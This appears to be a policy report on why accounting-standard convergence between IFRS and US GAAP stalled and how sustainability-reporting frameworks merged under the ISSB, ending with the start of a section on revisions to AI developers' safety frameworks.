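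The evidence covers only large companies, a few years and choices visible in published accounts. The IASB has since removed some of the options, including one that let companies delay reporting part of their pension gains and losses. But the result is still a useful addition to the count of 140 jurisdictions, which measures legal requirements rather than whether an investor can compare two companies.

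A national standard can even allow companies less choice than an international one. US GAAP allowed no choice on seven of the topics where IFRS did. It allowed choices on other topics, as the wine merchant and the oil producers found, so neither system was completely uniform.

### New differences since 2024

The two sets of standards were closest in the late 2010s, according to CFA Institute. After the split over loan losses, each board followed its own agenda, and the results began to appear in company accounts in 2024.

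Segment reporting was the first major case. The IASB had copied the American standard almost unchanged in the 2000s. Starting with annual reports for 2024, FASB requires companies to disclose more about the expenses of each line of business and to provide some of the information during the year as well. When CFA Institute reviewed the changes in August 2024, the IASB had no similar project.

The IASB's own major change, IFRS 18, takes effect in 2027 and requires companies to show a standard figure for operating profit. It also requires them to include some of the performance measures they define themselves in the notes to the accounts, where auditors have to check them. A company that advertises an "adjusted profit", for example, may have to explain it there. FASB was not working on an equivalent in 2024, although it had new rules on cryptocurrency and income tax disclosures due to take effect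 in 2025.

Much of this divergence is less serious than the split over loan losses. The new segment rules give investors more information about American companies than about companies that use IFRS, but they do not change how a company identifies its lines of business or calculates its total profit, so investors do not have to recalculate anything. New rules on measurement would harm comparability more. The IASB also had a separate project on business combinations, one of the areas that the boards had worked hardest to align.

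CFA Institute wants the boards to resume convergence. In its most recent survey on the subject, 91% of responding members supported a single set of standards for companies worldwide. Its members analyze accounts for a living and would gain from easier comparisons, while companies would pay most of the cost.

The boards have had other priorities. The IFRS Foundation reports that the IASB has completed about 20 major projects since 2022. To save money, the foundation is gradually reducing the board from 14 members to 10. In the same report, Andreas Barckow, then the IASB's chair, warned that pressure toward fragmentation in the world economy was growing and argued that this made consistent accounting standards more important.

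Both boards are also changing leaders. Barckow's term ended on June 30, 2026, and *IASB will have new chair by October* (Hood, 2026) reported that a permanent successor would probably not take over until October 1. *FAF picks Hillary H. Salo as next chair of FASB* (Umesh, 2026) reported that FASB's parent organization chose Salo in August to be the board's next chair.

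## Why did accounting convergence succeed in some places and stall in others?

The IASB cannot require any company to use its standards, so a country's companies generally use them because a public authority decided they should. The European Union passed a law in 2002 to adopt the standards, set a date and kept to it. From 2007 to 2012, the SEC considered a similar step for American companies but never made a decision. The two authorities differed in what they stood to gain, what they would have to give up, and how firmly they committed to a deadline.

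### The regulators' offer

A company that lists its shares abroad may have to prepare a second set of accounts under the host country's rules. International standards could spare it this expense, but only if the host country's regulator accepted them. Acceptance by securities regulators was therefore valuable to the IASC, the committee that wrote international standards before the IASB.

In 1995 the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) made an agreement with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national regulators such as the SEC. The IASC would complete a core set of standards. In return, IOSCO promised only to "consider endorsing" them for companies that listed or raised money in other countries, according to an IASC press release.

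The committee finished the last core standard in March 2000. Tokar (2000), in *A Regulator's Perspective on the Needs of the Capital Markets*, describes how the regulators assessed the standards. They started with over 850 issues, raised in more than 700 pages of comment letters. Their final report listed about 120 that still needed extra treatment. The drop overstates how much the standards improved, because the regulators also left out issues they considered minor. But 14 of the 30 standards they assessed were new or substantially revised.

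IOSCO's *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (2000) recommended that its members let foreign companies report under all 30 standards. Each regulator could still require more disclosure, insist on one of the options in a standard, or ask for a reconciliation showing how particular items would look under a different method. For example, if a company reported an office building at its market value, a regulator could ask what the company's results would have been using the original cost.

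The IOSCO resolution was a smaller gain than it seemed. Accountancy Age's *On the restructuring of the IASC* notes that all of IOSCO's major members except the United States and Canada already accepted the standards without conditions. The main remaining gain was easier access to American markets, but the resolution did not bind the SEC, which kept its reconciliation requirement for another seven years.

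The regulators also gained influence over the standard-setter. The SEC took a leading role in designing the reforms that turned the committee into the IASB (IFRS Foundation, 2012). By 2001 regulators had closely examined the new board's standards, but the law required very few companies to use them.

### Europe sets a date

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) created that duty. For financial years starting on or after January 1, 2005, companies listed on EU markets had to use international standards for their consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. The law applied directly in every member state, so no national parliament had to pass its own version. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the 2005 date in June 2000, which gave companies four and a half years' notice.

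The EU wanted a single capital market in which investors could compare companies from different countries. Its earlier accounting laws had not achieved this, and it had no complete standard of its own to protect. Each national system covered a fairly small group of listed companies. Replacing the national systems also gave companies accounts that investors outside Europe might accept.

Two features made the law easier to pass and follow. Member states could give some companies until 2007 to comply, including those listed outside the EU that already used another internationally accepted standard. The law also did not require companies to use the new standards in their separate accounts, which many countries use to calculate tax, so a country could change what investors saw without rewriting its tax code.

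The EU also kept the right to reject a standard. The Commission could approve one only if it served the "European public good", gave a true and fair view of a company, and provided useful information. This protected the EU from rules it strongly disliked, but also gave opponents of a standard somewhere to complain.

The European decision made IFRS more attractive elsewhere. Ramanna and Sletten found that between 2003 and 2008, countries aligned their rules more closely with IFRS when more of their economic partners had already adopted the standards. Economic ties to the EU had an especially large effect. The result held when the researchers tested several other explanations, though countries with close ties may also share lenders, audit firms and political pressures, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

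### Adoption without enforcement

A legal duty to use a standard does not ensure that companies apply it carefully. The EU left enforcement to its member states, which differed in how closely they checked companies' accounts. These differences let researchers ask whether investors benefited from the new standards or from better enforcement.

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 3,000 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS. One of its main measures was liquidity, or how easily investors can trade shares without moving the price. On average, liquidity improved around the time of the switch, but the benefits appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had good reasons to be open with investors.

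But strong enforcement in general could not fully explain the pattern. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) compared countries that tightened their checks on company accounts at about the same time as they switched to IFRS with countries that did not. The gains in liquidity were concentrated in five European countries that had tightened their checks. Countries that switched without tightening them gained little, even if their legal systems were already strong. Companies that faced tighter checks but did not switch to IFRS at the same time had similar gains to those that did both.

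That last comparison is the most informative, because it separates the effect of the new enforcement from the effect of the new standards. It does not completely settle the question, because governments that tightened enforcement may have made other improvements that the researchers could not observe.

Companies in the same country can also respond differently. *Adopting a Label* (Daske et al., 2013) separates companies whose reporting became more serious around the switch to IFRS from those that seemed to adopt it mainly in name. Only the serious group had better liquidity and a lower cost of raising money.

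### The SEC's deadlines

Until 2007, foreign companies listed in the United States had to show what their profit and shareholders' equity would have been under US GAAP. The SEC was concerned that this discouraged foreign listings. The EU was also planning to make American companies listed in Europe reconcile their accounts to IFRS, according to *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, Daske and colleagues, 2025). In November 2007 the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously to drop the US requirement for companies that used IFRS.

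Each side was in effect accepting the other's standard. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, had said in a Dublin speech that a new European requirement would harm "our mutual recognition efforts" (IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007)). But the SEC accepted IFRS only in the form the IASB had issued. A company that used a national variant still had to reconcile its accounts to US GAAP, so countries had a reason to leave the standards unaltered.

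SEC chair Christopher Cox had already asked why a foreign company should be able to choose between US GAAP and IFRS when an otherwise identical American company could not. The commission asked for comments on giving American companies the same choice, and in August 2008 it voted for a much more ambitious plan.

The SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* set conditions under which American companies could be required to use IFRS starting in 2014. The conditions included more secure funding for the IASB and the completion of its joint projects with FASB. The SEC would decide in 2011 whether they had been met.

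The vote was unanimous, but the commissioners disagreed about whether some companies should be able to switch early. The Republicans wanted a company to reconcile its accounts once and then use IFRS alone. The Democrats preferred to make the company also publish some US GAAP figures every year, so that it could switch back if the SEC later rejected IFRS. But this requirement would have removed much of the saving that might persuade a company to switch.

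The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed less than three weeks after the vote, and the SEC did not publish the plan until November. Mary Schapiro, who succeeded Cox in January 2009, had more urgent problems and doubted the IASB's independence. In February 2010 the SEC's *Commission Statement in Support of Convergence and Global Accounting Standards* (2010) reaffirmed the goal of global standards. But the commission withdrew the proposal for early use and moved the likely starting date to 2015 or 2016. It still planned to decide in 2011 but did not.

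A company that spent money preparing for 2014 would have been ready for a change that never came. Waiting was sensible, but it helped to preserve one obstacle to the change, unfamiliarity with IFRS. The SEC's staff found in 2012 that most companies' employees knew little or nothing about IFRS. Investors who followed only American companies were reluctant to learn the standards until they knew what the SEC would do.

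### What the SEC's staff found in 2012

On July 13, 2012, the SEC's staff published its final report on whether and how to bring IFRS into the American system. The staff made no recommendation, though it wrote that people who worked with the standards generally saw them as "high quality", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC report offers detailed look at IFRS* (2012).

The staff did find gaps in IFRS, which had little guidance on oil, gas and mining, on insurance, and on companies with regulated prices, such as electric utilities. Some American regulators relied on the existing rules for these industries and told the staff that losing them would make their work harder. The concern about utilities proved reasonable, since the IASB took until 2026 to issue its standard on regulated prices. The staff also thought that the IASB's interpretations committee was too slow to resolve disputes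 and that companies in different countries applied the same standards too differently.

Another concern was control, because the IASB writes rules for the whole world and has no duty to put American investors first. Minke-Girard (2012) explained in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* that the staff thought the United States might need to keep an active FASB that could approve each international standard. Under one version of this approach, FASB would accept the vast majority of standards unchanged but could modify a few and fill gaps.

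The cost of full adoption would fall on about 10,000 companies that filed reports with the SEC. Many said adoption could be one of the most expensive accounting changes ever required of them, and questioned whether it would be worth it. Small companies without foreign operations were the most worried, because they would pay for new systems and training without gaining much from easier comparisons with foreign rivals.

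US GAAP also appears by name throughout federal and state laws, regulations and private contracts. If the SEC had replaced it outright, legislators, regulators and companies might have had to rewrite many of them. Several regulators therefore preferred to put the content of IFRS into US GAAP and keep the name (Hamilton 2012, *SEC Staff Issues Report on Incorporating IFRS into US Financial Reporting System*).

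If US GAAP kept its name, loan contracts that cited it would still refer to a valid standard, but a new rule could lower a borrower's reported profit enough to put it in default.

The staff concluded that the vast majority of people in American capital markets opposed making the IASB's standards directly binding, but that many supported incorporating them in some other way. The commission added a note that it had not made any policy decision. It had not yet answered the basic question of whether the change would benefit American investors.

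In its reply, the IFRS Foundation pointed out that other countries had solved many of these problems. Some had kept references to national rules in their laws and declared IFRS equivalent to them. After ten years of joint work, the United States also had smaller accounting differences to bridge than earlier adopters. The foundation had an interest in American adoption, but both points weaken the claim that a switch was impossible.

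The foundation also replied that it had found no country that had successfully adopted IFRS one standard at a time. The standards refer to one another, so a company using half of them would need many temporary rules. Yet more American companies preferred a gradual transition managed by FASB, which they considered the least disruptive method.

### The inventory tax rule

The tax rule that made it hard to ban the newest-first inventory method, known as last-in, first-out (LIFO), is also an obstacle to adopting IFRS, which forbids LIFO. Companies can use LIFO for tax only if they also use it in their published accounts, so a company that switched to IFRS would lose the tax benefit unless the government changed the rule.

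The table shows the effect on the wine merchant from the first section, at the current federal tax rate of 21%. It assumes the merchant counts the oldest case as sold first under IFRS.

| | Profit in the accounts | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GAAP with LIFO | $60 | $60 | $12.60 |
| IFRS, tax rule unchanged | $100 | $100 | $21.00 |
| IFRS, tax rule relaxed | $100 | $60 | $12.60 |

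Switching to IFRS costs the merchant an extra $8.40 in tax this year. If the merchant sells the second case for $200 next year and then closes the business, the total tax is the same either way, so LIFO only postpones the payment. But if the merchant keeps buying new stock at rising prices, LIFO can postpone it for decades.

Ending that delay can be expensive for an established company. Suppose a manufacturer's inventory is worth $20 million under LIFO and $50 million if it counts the oldest goods as sold first. Switching would add the $30 million difference to its taxable income and create a tax bill of $6.3 million, which it could normally spread over several years. It would owe this tax even if its sales had not increased.

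Bringing IFRS into US GAAP under the old name would not resolve the conflict, because the conflict is over the method itself. Congress could remove the conflict by changing the law. A group of companies that use LIFO argued that the Treasury already had broad power to let them keep using LIFO for tax. The last row of the table shows the result. Companies would then have to track another difference between their accounts and their tax returns.

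The tax rule gives some companies a good reason to oppose compulsory IFRS, but it is a weak argument against voluntary use, because a company that uses LIFO could stay with US GAAP. The same is true of most of the switching costs in the 2012 report. We have to look at the commissioners to explain why the SEC did not allow even voluntary use.

### Three positions and five votes

Becker and colleagues interviewed one former SEC chair, four former commissioners and nine former senior staff members in 2019, and compared their recollections with public records. They found that views on IFRS largely followed party lines. Republicans favored letting companies choose whether to use IFRS, consistent with their general support for free markets. Democrats worried that IFRS gave managers too much discretion and that even voluntary use would be hard to reverse.

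The SEC has five members and needs three votes to pass a rule. In 2012 two Republicans wanted to let companies choose between U.S. and international standards. Schapiro, the chair, and one Democrat leaned toward having FASB approve international standards. The remaining Democrat, Luis Aguilar, saw no urgent need to change a system that worked. No position had a majority, and neither pair wanted the other's solution.

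According to the interviews, the staff finished its report several months before the SEC released it, but the commissioners could not agree on what to conclude from it. The two Republicans asked for the note saying that the SEC had not made a policy decision, so that a later commission could still make one. The lack of a recommendation was therefore partly a political compromise, and it does not prove that the technical problems were too hard to solve.

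The study is limited because Schapiro and two of the commissioners declined to be interviewed, and the others were recalling events from at least seven years earlier. The SEC's workload is a simpler explanation for some of the delay. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Paul Beswick, the SEC's chief accountant, said in 2013 that new laws, including the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, had taken up much of the commission's time. But workload is a weaker explanation for why the SEC never returned to the question.

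The commissioners had voted unanimously in 2007 and 2008 to ask for comments or publish proposals, which did not require the Democrats to accept a permanent change. The disagreement became decisive only when the next step would have been hard to undo.

### Did ending reconciliation remove the pressure to converge?

Some critics wanted the SEC to keep the reconciliation requirement until the two sets of standards matched. Reconciliation was expensive for foreign companies, which gave them a reason to support convergence, and it showed investors how much the remaining differences affected profit. Roel Campos, a commissioner at the time, disagreed that ending the requirement would remove the incentive to converge, arguing that convergence had large benefits of its own (Compliance Week (2007)).

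The boards agreed in 2009 to intensify their work, and their joint revenue standard came out in 2014. If the critics were right, the work should have slowed soon after November 2007. Other projects did stall or fail, but the financial crisis had changed the boards' priorities by then.

The boards also had new reasons to continue. The SEC's 2008 plan made progress on convergence a condition for American adoption of IFRS, and the IASB stood to gain much more from adoption than from an end to reconciliation. G20 leaders began to call for global standards the same year. These pressures may have made up for the pressure that the SEC had removed.

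The partnership between the boards weakened as American adoption became less likely. In July 2012, in response to the staff report, the IASB's chair, Hans Hoogervorst, said that "the era of convergence is coming to an end". By December the strain was obvious when the two boards' chairs shared a stage, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB, IASB union fragile amid SEC indecision on IFRS* (2012). The fading prospect of adoption, the larger incentive, fits the timing of this decline better than the end of reconciliation does.

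In February 2010, before the report came out, the IASB's overseers had also stopped treating convergence as a goal in its own right and concentrated on persuading countries to adopt IFRS, as Hamilton (2010) reported in *IASB Abandons IFRS Convergence as Independent Objective*. European accountants had argued that the remaining differences were too small to justify the growing complexity. Even without the SEC's indecision, the boards might have done less together once they had dealt with the easier topics.

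### Pressure on the IASB

An authority that can make a standard binding can also demand changes to it. The EU did so in November 2004, when it approved the IASB's main standard on financial instruments but left out two parts. One covered when companies could report debts and other items at market value, and the other how banks accounted for protection against changes in interest rates. Banks, especially in France, had strongly opposed the interest-rate rules.

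The IASB revised the part on market value, and the EU approved the new version in 2005. The exception for banks remained, though few companies used it. The exception probably did little damage to comparability, but it showed that the EU was willing to change a standard it disliked.

That made European pressure more credible during the financial crisis. European governments wanted the October 2008 change that let banks stop reporting some assets at market value. The IASB's trustees allowed it to skip its usual procedure, and it made the change within days without asking for public comments. This damaged the board's claim to independence.

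The IASB did not always give in to political pressure. In 2009 FASB changed its guidance on market values and on losses after a consultation of only 15 days. Politicians wanted the IASB to make the same changes, but it resisted, according to The Accountant. FASB had also faced political pressure, so the 2008 episode does not show that a national board would have been more independent.

Outsiders can also gain influence through funding. The IFRS Foundation cannot compel anyone to pay for the IASB's work. In 2012 the SEC's staff expected about a quarter of the foundation's funding to come from seven large audit firms, which have to apply the standards and advise clients on them. The staff also noted that the SEC might not be able to contribute directly unless Congress provided the money, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

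The foundation replied that the United States was a large part of the funding problem. An American contribution in proportion to the size of its economy would have been just over £4 million in 2012, but the foundation expected to receive only £1.3 million. Americans held 20–25% of the seats on the foundation's bodies, while American sources provided less than 10% of the contributions it received from countries. The SEC's doubts about funding were reasonable, but the United States could have reduced them by contributing a few million pounds more a year.

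Funding has since become a threat to the 2007 agreement. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation created a second board to write sustainability reporting standards, so its trustees now have to raise money for both boards. Atkins, who had returned to the SEC as chair, warned in a Paris speech on September 10, 2025, that the SEC might have to review its decision to end reconciliation if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding" (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

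The SEC had discussed the IASB's funding when it adopted the 2007 rule, so Atkins's condition was not new. But he also objected to the foundation's work on sustainability, so his threat could push the foundation to reduce support for its new sustainability board as well as to protect the IASB.

Bringing back reconciliation would be costly. More than 350 foreign companies were already filing IFRS accounts with the SEC in 2012. The EU could respond by making American companies reconcile their accounts to IFRS, which Atkins warned against in 2007. Mutual recognition saved companies money without requiring identical rules, but it can end if either side loses confidence in the other's standard-setter.

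### Features that helped and hindered

The ratings below refer to how well the evidence shows that a feature affected the outcome, not to how large the effect was.

| Feature | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty with a fixed date | Helped: made listed EU companies adopt IFRS | Strong: the law directly required the change |
| Access to foreign markets | Helped: gave the IASC a reason to improve its standards | Moderate: many standards changed under the 1995 agreement, but some might have changed anyway |
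| Economic partners that had already adopted | Helped: encouraged other countries, especially small ones, to follow | Moderate: the pattern held across countries, but partners may share other pressures |
| Tighter enforcement | Helped: made investors more likely to benefit, though countries could adopt without it | Moderate to strong: companies with tighter checks had similar gains whether or not they switched |
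| Limited scope and a right to reject standards | Helped: let EU countries protect their tax systems and made the law easier to accept | Weak to moderate: plausible, but there is no comparable law without these features |
| A complete and trusted national standard | Hindered: reduced what the United States could gain by switching | Moderate: commissioners and companies both gave this reason |
| Tax rules, laws and contracts tied to US GAAP | Hindered: made compulsory IFRS more expensive | Strong for the existence of the costs, weak as an explanation for refusing voluntary use |
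| No majority for any one route | Hindered: left the SEC without a decision | Moderate: interviews and public statements agree, but some key people did not take part |
| Repeatedly postponed decisions | Hindered: gave companies and investors little reason to prepare | Moderate: the 2012 findings fit, but people also had other reasons to wait |
| Insecure funding for the IASB | Hindered: weakened American confidence in its independence | Moderate: the SEC raised the issue repeatedly, but more money might not have changed any votes |
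| End of reconciliation | May have hindered: removed a cost that encouraged convergence | Weak: major joint work continued for years afterward |

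## How did rival sustainability-reporting frameworks merge?

Sustainability reports cover subjects such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions, its treatment of workers and its exposure to climate change. By 2020 companies could choose among several voluntary frameworks for writing them, and many used more than one. By 2023 several of those frameworks had merged into one set of international standards. By contrast, FASB and the IASB worked together for more than a decade and still left many differences between their accounting rules. But the sustainability merger mainly united frameworks written for investors and left out the best-known one written for a wider public.

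### The main frameworks

| Framework | What companies reported | Main audience | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | Their effects on the economy, the environment and people | Workers, communities, investors and others | Still separate |
| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Issues likely to affect their finances, with different measures for each industry | Investors | Joined the integrated-reporting council in 2021, then the IFRS Foundation in 2022 |
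| International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) | How they create value from money and other resources, such as skills and nature | Investors | Same as SASB |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | Climate and environmental information in their main annual reports | Investors | Joined the IFRS Foundation in 2022 |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | How climate change could affect their finances | Investors, lenders and insurers | Disbanded in 2023, after the new standards took in its recommendations |

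A sixth organization, CDP, collects environmental data from companies through its own questionnaire. It started the CDSB but has stayed independent.

These frameworks overlapped, so a company with a factory on a flood plain might have described its flood risk three times, under the task force's headings, under SASB's and for CDP. GRI's standards board said in *A powerful interim step towards a single, coherent global set* (2020) that companies most wanted a simpler system without repeated disclosures. Companies therefore expected a merger to save them work, whereas small American oil producers had expected a common accounting method to hurt them.

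### From a joint statement to a common standard

On September 11, 2020, five of the organizations (CDP, CDSB, GRI, IIRC and SASB) published their *Statement of Intent to Work Together Towards Comprehensive Corporate Reporting* (2020). They promised joint guidance on using their frameworks together, according to IAS Plus' *Towards comprehensive corporate reporting* (2020), but did not promise to merge.

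According to Materiality Tracker, a website on reporting standards, the statement sorted information into three nested rings. The outer ring held a company's significant effects on the economy, the environment and people. The middle ring held the sustainability issues that affect the company's own value, and the innermost ring held what its financial accounts already showed. SASB, the IIRC, the CDSB and the task force mainly covered the middle ring, while GRI covered the outer one.

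Investors and securities regulators wanted more than coordination. CFA Institute (2020) welcomed the statement and said it supported global sustainability standards, as it had long supported global accounting standards. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, was an early supporter of a single board to bring the standard-setters together (Accounting Today, *IOSCO endorses ISSB standards*).

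In October 2020 the IFRS Foundation asked for views on whether the world needed an international sustainability standards board and what role the Foundation should play, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Announces Official Launch of International Sustainability Standards Board*. While the Foundation was deciding, SASB and the IIRC merged to form the Value Reporting Foundation.

On November 3, 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), published prototype standards, and said it would absorb the CDSB and the Value Reporting Foundation. According to the IFRS Foundation, it completed the merger with the CDSB in January 2022 and with the Value Reporting Foundation that August, taking on staff from both. The CDSB then stopped issuing guidance, according to its web page *IFRS Foundation announces International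 Sustainability Standards Board*. Companies could keep using its existing guidance for a while, but nobody would update it.

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 requires companies to disclose the sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could affect their finances. IFRS S2 covers climate change, including emissions, physical risks such as floods, and the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. IOSCO (2023) endorsed both standards on July 25, less than three years after the joint statement.

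### Why the merger was quick

The frameworks merged under the IFRS Foundation, an established body whose accounting standards most jurisdictions already used. Investors therefore trusted it, and many regulators had experience bringing its standards into national rules. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) adds that governments saw the ISSB's standards as neutral because they came from neither the United States nor the EU. Merging under the Foundation also let SASB and the CDSB avoid an argument about which should take over the other.

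The ISSB reused much of the older material. Under IFRS S1, companies have to consider SASB's industry standards when they decide what to disclose. Both new standards also use the task force's four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company that already reported under those headings could keep its outline and much of its text, and add what the new standards required.

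IOSCO's members supervise about 95% of the world's financial markets, according to Accountancy Age's *IOSCO chair* (2023), and governments relied on IOSCO to judge whether the ISSB's standards were good enough for investors. IOSCO worked with the ISSB for two years while the board wrote the standards, then endorsed them about a month after publication. With accounting standards, IOSCO had taken five years to move from its 1995 agreement to a recommendation.

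These features were all present at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. GRI is a partial comparison because it signed the same joint statement and its users also complained about repetition, but it stayed out of the merger.

### Format and purpose

GRI had a different purpose from the frameworks that merged, and no change of layout could remove that difference.

Suppose one framework has a cement company report its total emissions and another has it report emissions per million dollars of sales. A company that emits 2 million tonnes and has sales of $500 million would report 2 million tonnes under the first and 4,000 tonnes per million dollars under the second. These frameworks differ in format, so either could adopt the other's measure and readers would lose little.

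Suppose a paper mill pollutes a river and costs fishing families downstream $3 million a year. The mill makes a profit of $200 million, breaks no law and pays nothing for the damage. The families need to know about the pollution, but an investor who cares only about the mill's future profits may not. A framework for investors could therefore let the mill leave the pollution out of its report, and readers could not calculate it from the rest. Under GRI's framework, the harm to the families would be a reason to report it.

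The boundary between the two purposes can move. If the government makes the mill compensate the families, the pollution also becomes a financial issue. Until then, somebody has to decide whether a report should serve the families as readers. That decision is largely political, unlike the choice of units, which technical staff can agree on.

GRI could accept the ISSB because the new board left the wider audience to others. GRI welcomed a baseline for investors in *Moves to expand disclosure for financial markets are welcome* (2021), on the day the foundation announced it. In December 2026 GRI was still presenting the two sets of standards as complementary. According to Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026), GRI found that 80% of companies reporting under the ISSB's standards also refer to GRI, and that 75% of GRI's users also disclose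 financially important sustainability information. GRI has an interest in showing that companies need both, and a company can refer to GRI's standards without following all of them. Still, based on these figures, many companies appear to have settled on using two frameworks.

Switzerland plans to require companies to report either under the EU's standards or under the ISSB's and GRI's together, according to Accountancy Europe's *Sustainability update* (2026).

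### The EU's choice in 2026

The EU wrote its own rules, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). They use "double materiality", which means a company reports both the issues that affect its finances and its effects on people and the environment. In principle, a report that covers both could also satisfy the ISSB. The EU considered making this possible in 2026 but decided against it.

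Emmanuel Faber, the ISSB's chair, offered to recognize the EU as a "full ISSB adopter" if it adjusted its standards. European reports would have to include everything the ISSB required and separate it clearly from information about a company's effects on the world, so that investors could find it. German companies were among the offer's supporters because one report could then meet both sets of rules.

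Opponents feared that the separation would turn a company's effects on the world into secondary information. The French employers' federation and the French Banking Federation were among those who warned of a two-tier system, according to TriplePundit. Ducoulombier made a similar argument in *Europe should not trade away its sustainability reporting model*, adding that companies would have to change reporting systems they had only just begun to use. Ducoulombier also argued that the United States, the main foreign market for European companies seeking investors, did not require ISSB reports anyway.

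The European Commission left the proposal out of its May draft. Ries-Coward (2026) explains in *European Commission Launches Consultation On Final Drafts Of The Revised ESRS* that companies wanting to comply with both sets of standards would need to make additional disclosures and be careful with European exemptions that are more generous than the ISSB's.

Yet the Commission did remove a difference in how companies count emissions. Suppose a company runs a refinery that emits 1 million tonnes a year, but a partner controls the refinery's finances. The company counts all the emissions under an operational control test and none under a financial control test. The revised European standards let companies use either test, which brings the standards closer to global practice. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS*, a comparison by the Belgian auditors' institute IBR-IRE, warns that this flexibility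 may make companies harder to compare. It also confirms that complying with the European standards does not automatically mean complying with the ISSB's.

The Commission therefore compromised on a method of measurement but refused, in the same text, to change the audience. Purpose was probably not its only reason for refusing, since the proposal also came late and would have meant extra work for companies. But IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reports that even some investor groups were pleased that the Commission kept double materiality.

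The EU has meanwhile made its own rules much lighter. The revised standards cut the number of mandatory data points by more than 60%, and the Commission expects them to reduce each company's reporting costs by more than 30% (EUbusiness, *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses*, 2026). They came into force on November 10, 2026, and apply to financial years starting in 2027 or later, though companies can use them for 2026 (XBRL, *Revised ESRS become law*). A separate law limits compulsory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million (ACTMedia, *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn't Going Away*, 2026). EU countries have until March 2027 to write that limit into national law.

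### How many jurisdictions use the ISSB's standards?

S&P Global (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by July 22, 2026. An earlier S&P Global (2026) count was 21 at the start of the year, but it included only jurisdictions where reporting had begun by January 1, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

Other counts are higher because they include governments that are still preparing. TriplePundit reported in October 2026 that close to 50 countries had taken steps toward adoption. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards, were using them in some other way or were finalizing plans to introduce them. IPE points out that this figure included the EU, which later decided against a direct route to compliance.

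Jurisdictions also differ in what they adopt. Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore took the standards unchanged. Australia removed references to industry-specific climate measures, and Jordan made only the climate-related parts compulsory. China added double materiality. Brazil was one of the first adopters, but in June 2026 it retreated from compulsory reporting and let companies explain why they had not complied. According to Ducoulombier, only about a third of the more than 40 jurisdictions that have decided to use the standards in some form are full adopters.

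The United States has gone in the opposite direction. In March 2024 the SEC issued its own climate-disclosure rule. The SEC acknowledged that the rule was similar to the ISSB's standards but declined to let companies use those standards instead, according to Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards*. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court. IOSCO's endorsement did not oblige the SEC to require climate reports. A better common standard could not settle the US dispute, which was about whether the government should require climate disclosure at all.

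Companies have converged more slowly than standard-setters. Umesh (2026) reports in *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* that many large companies are moving toward the ISSB's or the EU's standards. But O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* that a survey by three accounting bodies found companies worldwide still use a mix of standards.

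### Did companies have little to lose?

The merger may have been easy because companies had not yet invested much in any one framework. The dates give this explanation some support. The task force had published its recommendations only in 2017, and SASB had finished its full set of standards in 2018. GRI, which stayed separate, had worked with companies for more than two decades.

However, environmental reporting was already common. CDP Turkey reports that 8,400 companies, with more than half of the world's stock market value, had disclosed data through CDP in the year before the joint statement. Many of them must have spent money collecting that data, so they had something to lose from a badly designed standard. This does not show that companies abandoned an established framework, because CDP did not merge either.

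How much companies lost depended on what the new standard changed. A company might have spent $2 million measuring its emissions and $200,000 arranging the results for one framework. It would have to replace $200,000 of work if the new standard changed only the presentation, but might have to replace all $2.2 million if the measurements changed too. By reusing older texts, the ISSB could protect much of what companies had spent on measurement, so a quick merger does not prove that they had invested little.

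Companies also gave up little control. Outside organizations had written the frameworks, so a company that moved from SASB's standards to the ISSB's did not have to abandon rules it had written itself.

The European revision suggests that past spending matters less when a change reduces future work. Ducoulombier objected to closer alignment with the ISSB partly because companies had just built systems for the European standards. But the Commission then removed many data points that those systems already collected.

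## Are company safety frameworks becoming entrenched?

An AI developer that accepted a common standard would have to give up part of a framework it wrote itself, unlike the companies that moved to the ISSB's sustainability standards. The five signs of lock-in can help show whether that is becoming harder. So far, companies have changed the text of their frameworks easily, but governments are writing laws that let each company set its own thresholds.

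### Frequent revisions

A locked-in framework would have few substantive revisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have issued at least 15 versions of their frameworks since September 2023. Anthropic's entries in the table come from its current policy and its public log (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First framework, with a promise to pause |
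| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No release of models above "medium" risk |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Stopped naming tests in advance, allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, and added a threshold for AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommended a security level for each threshold |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two |
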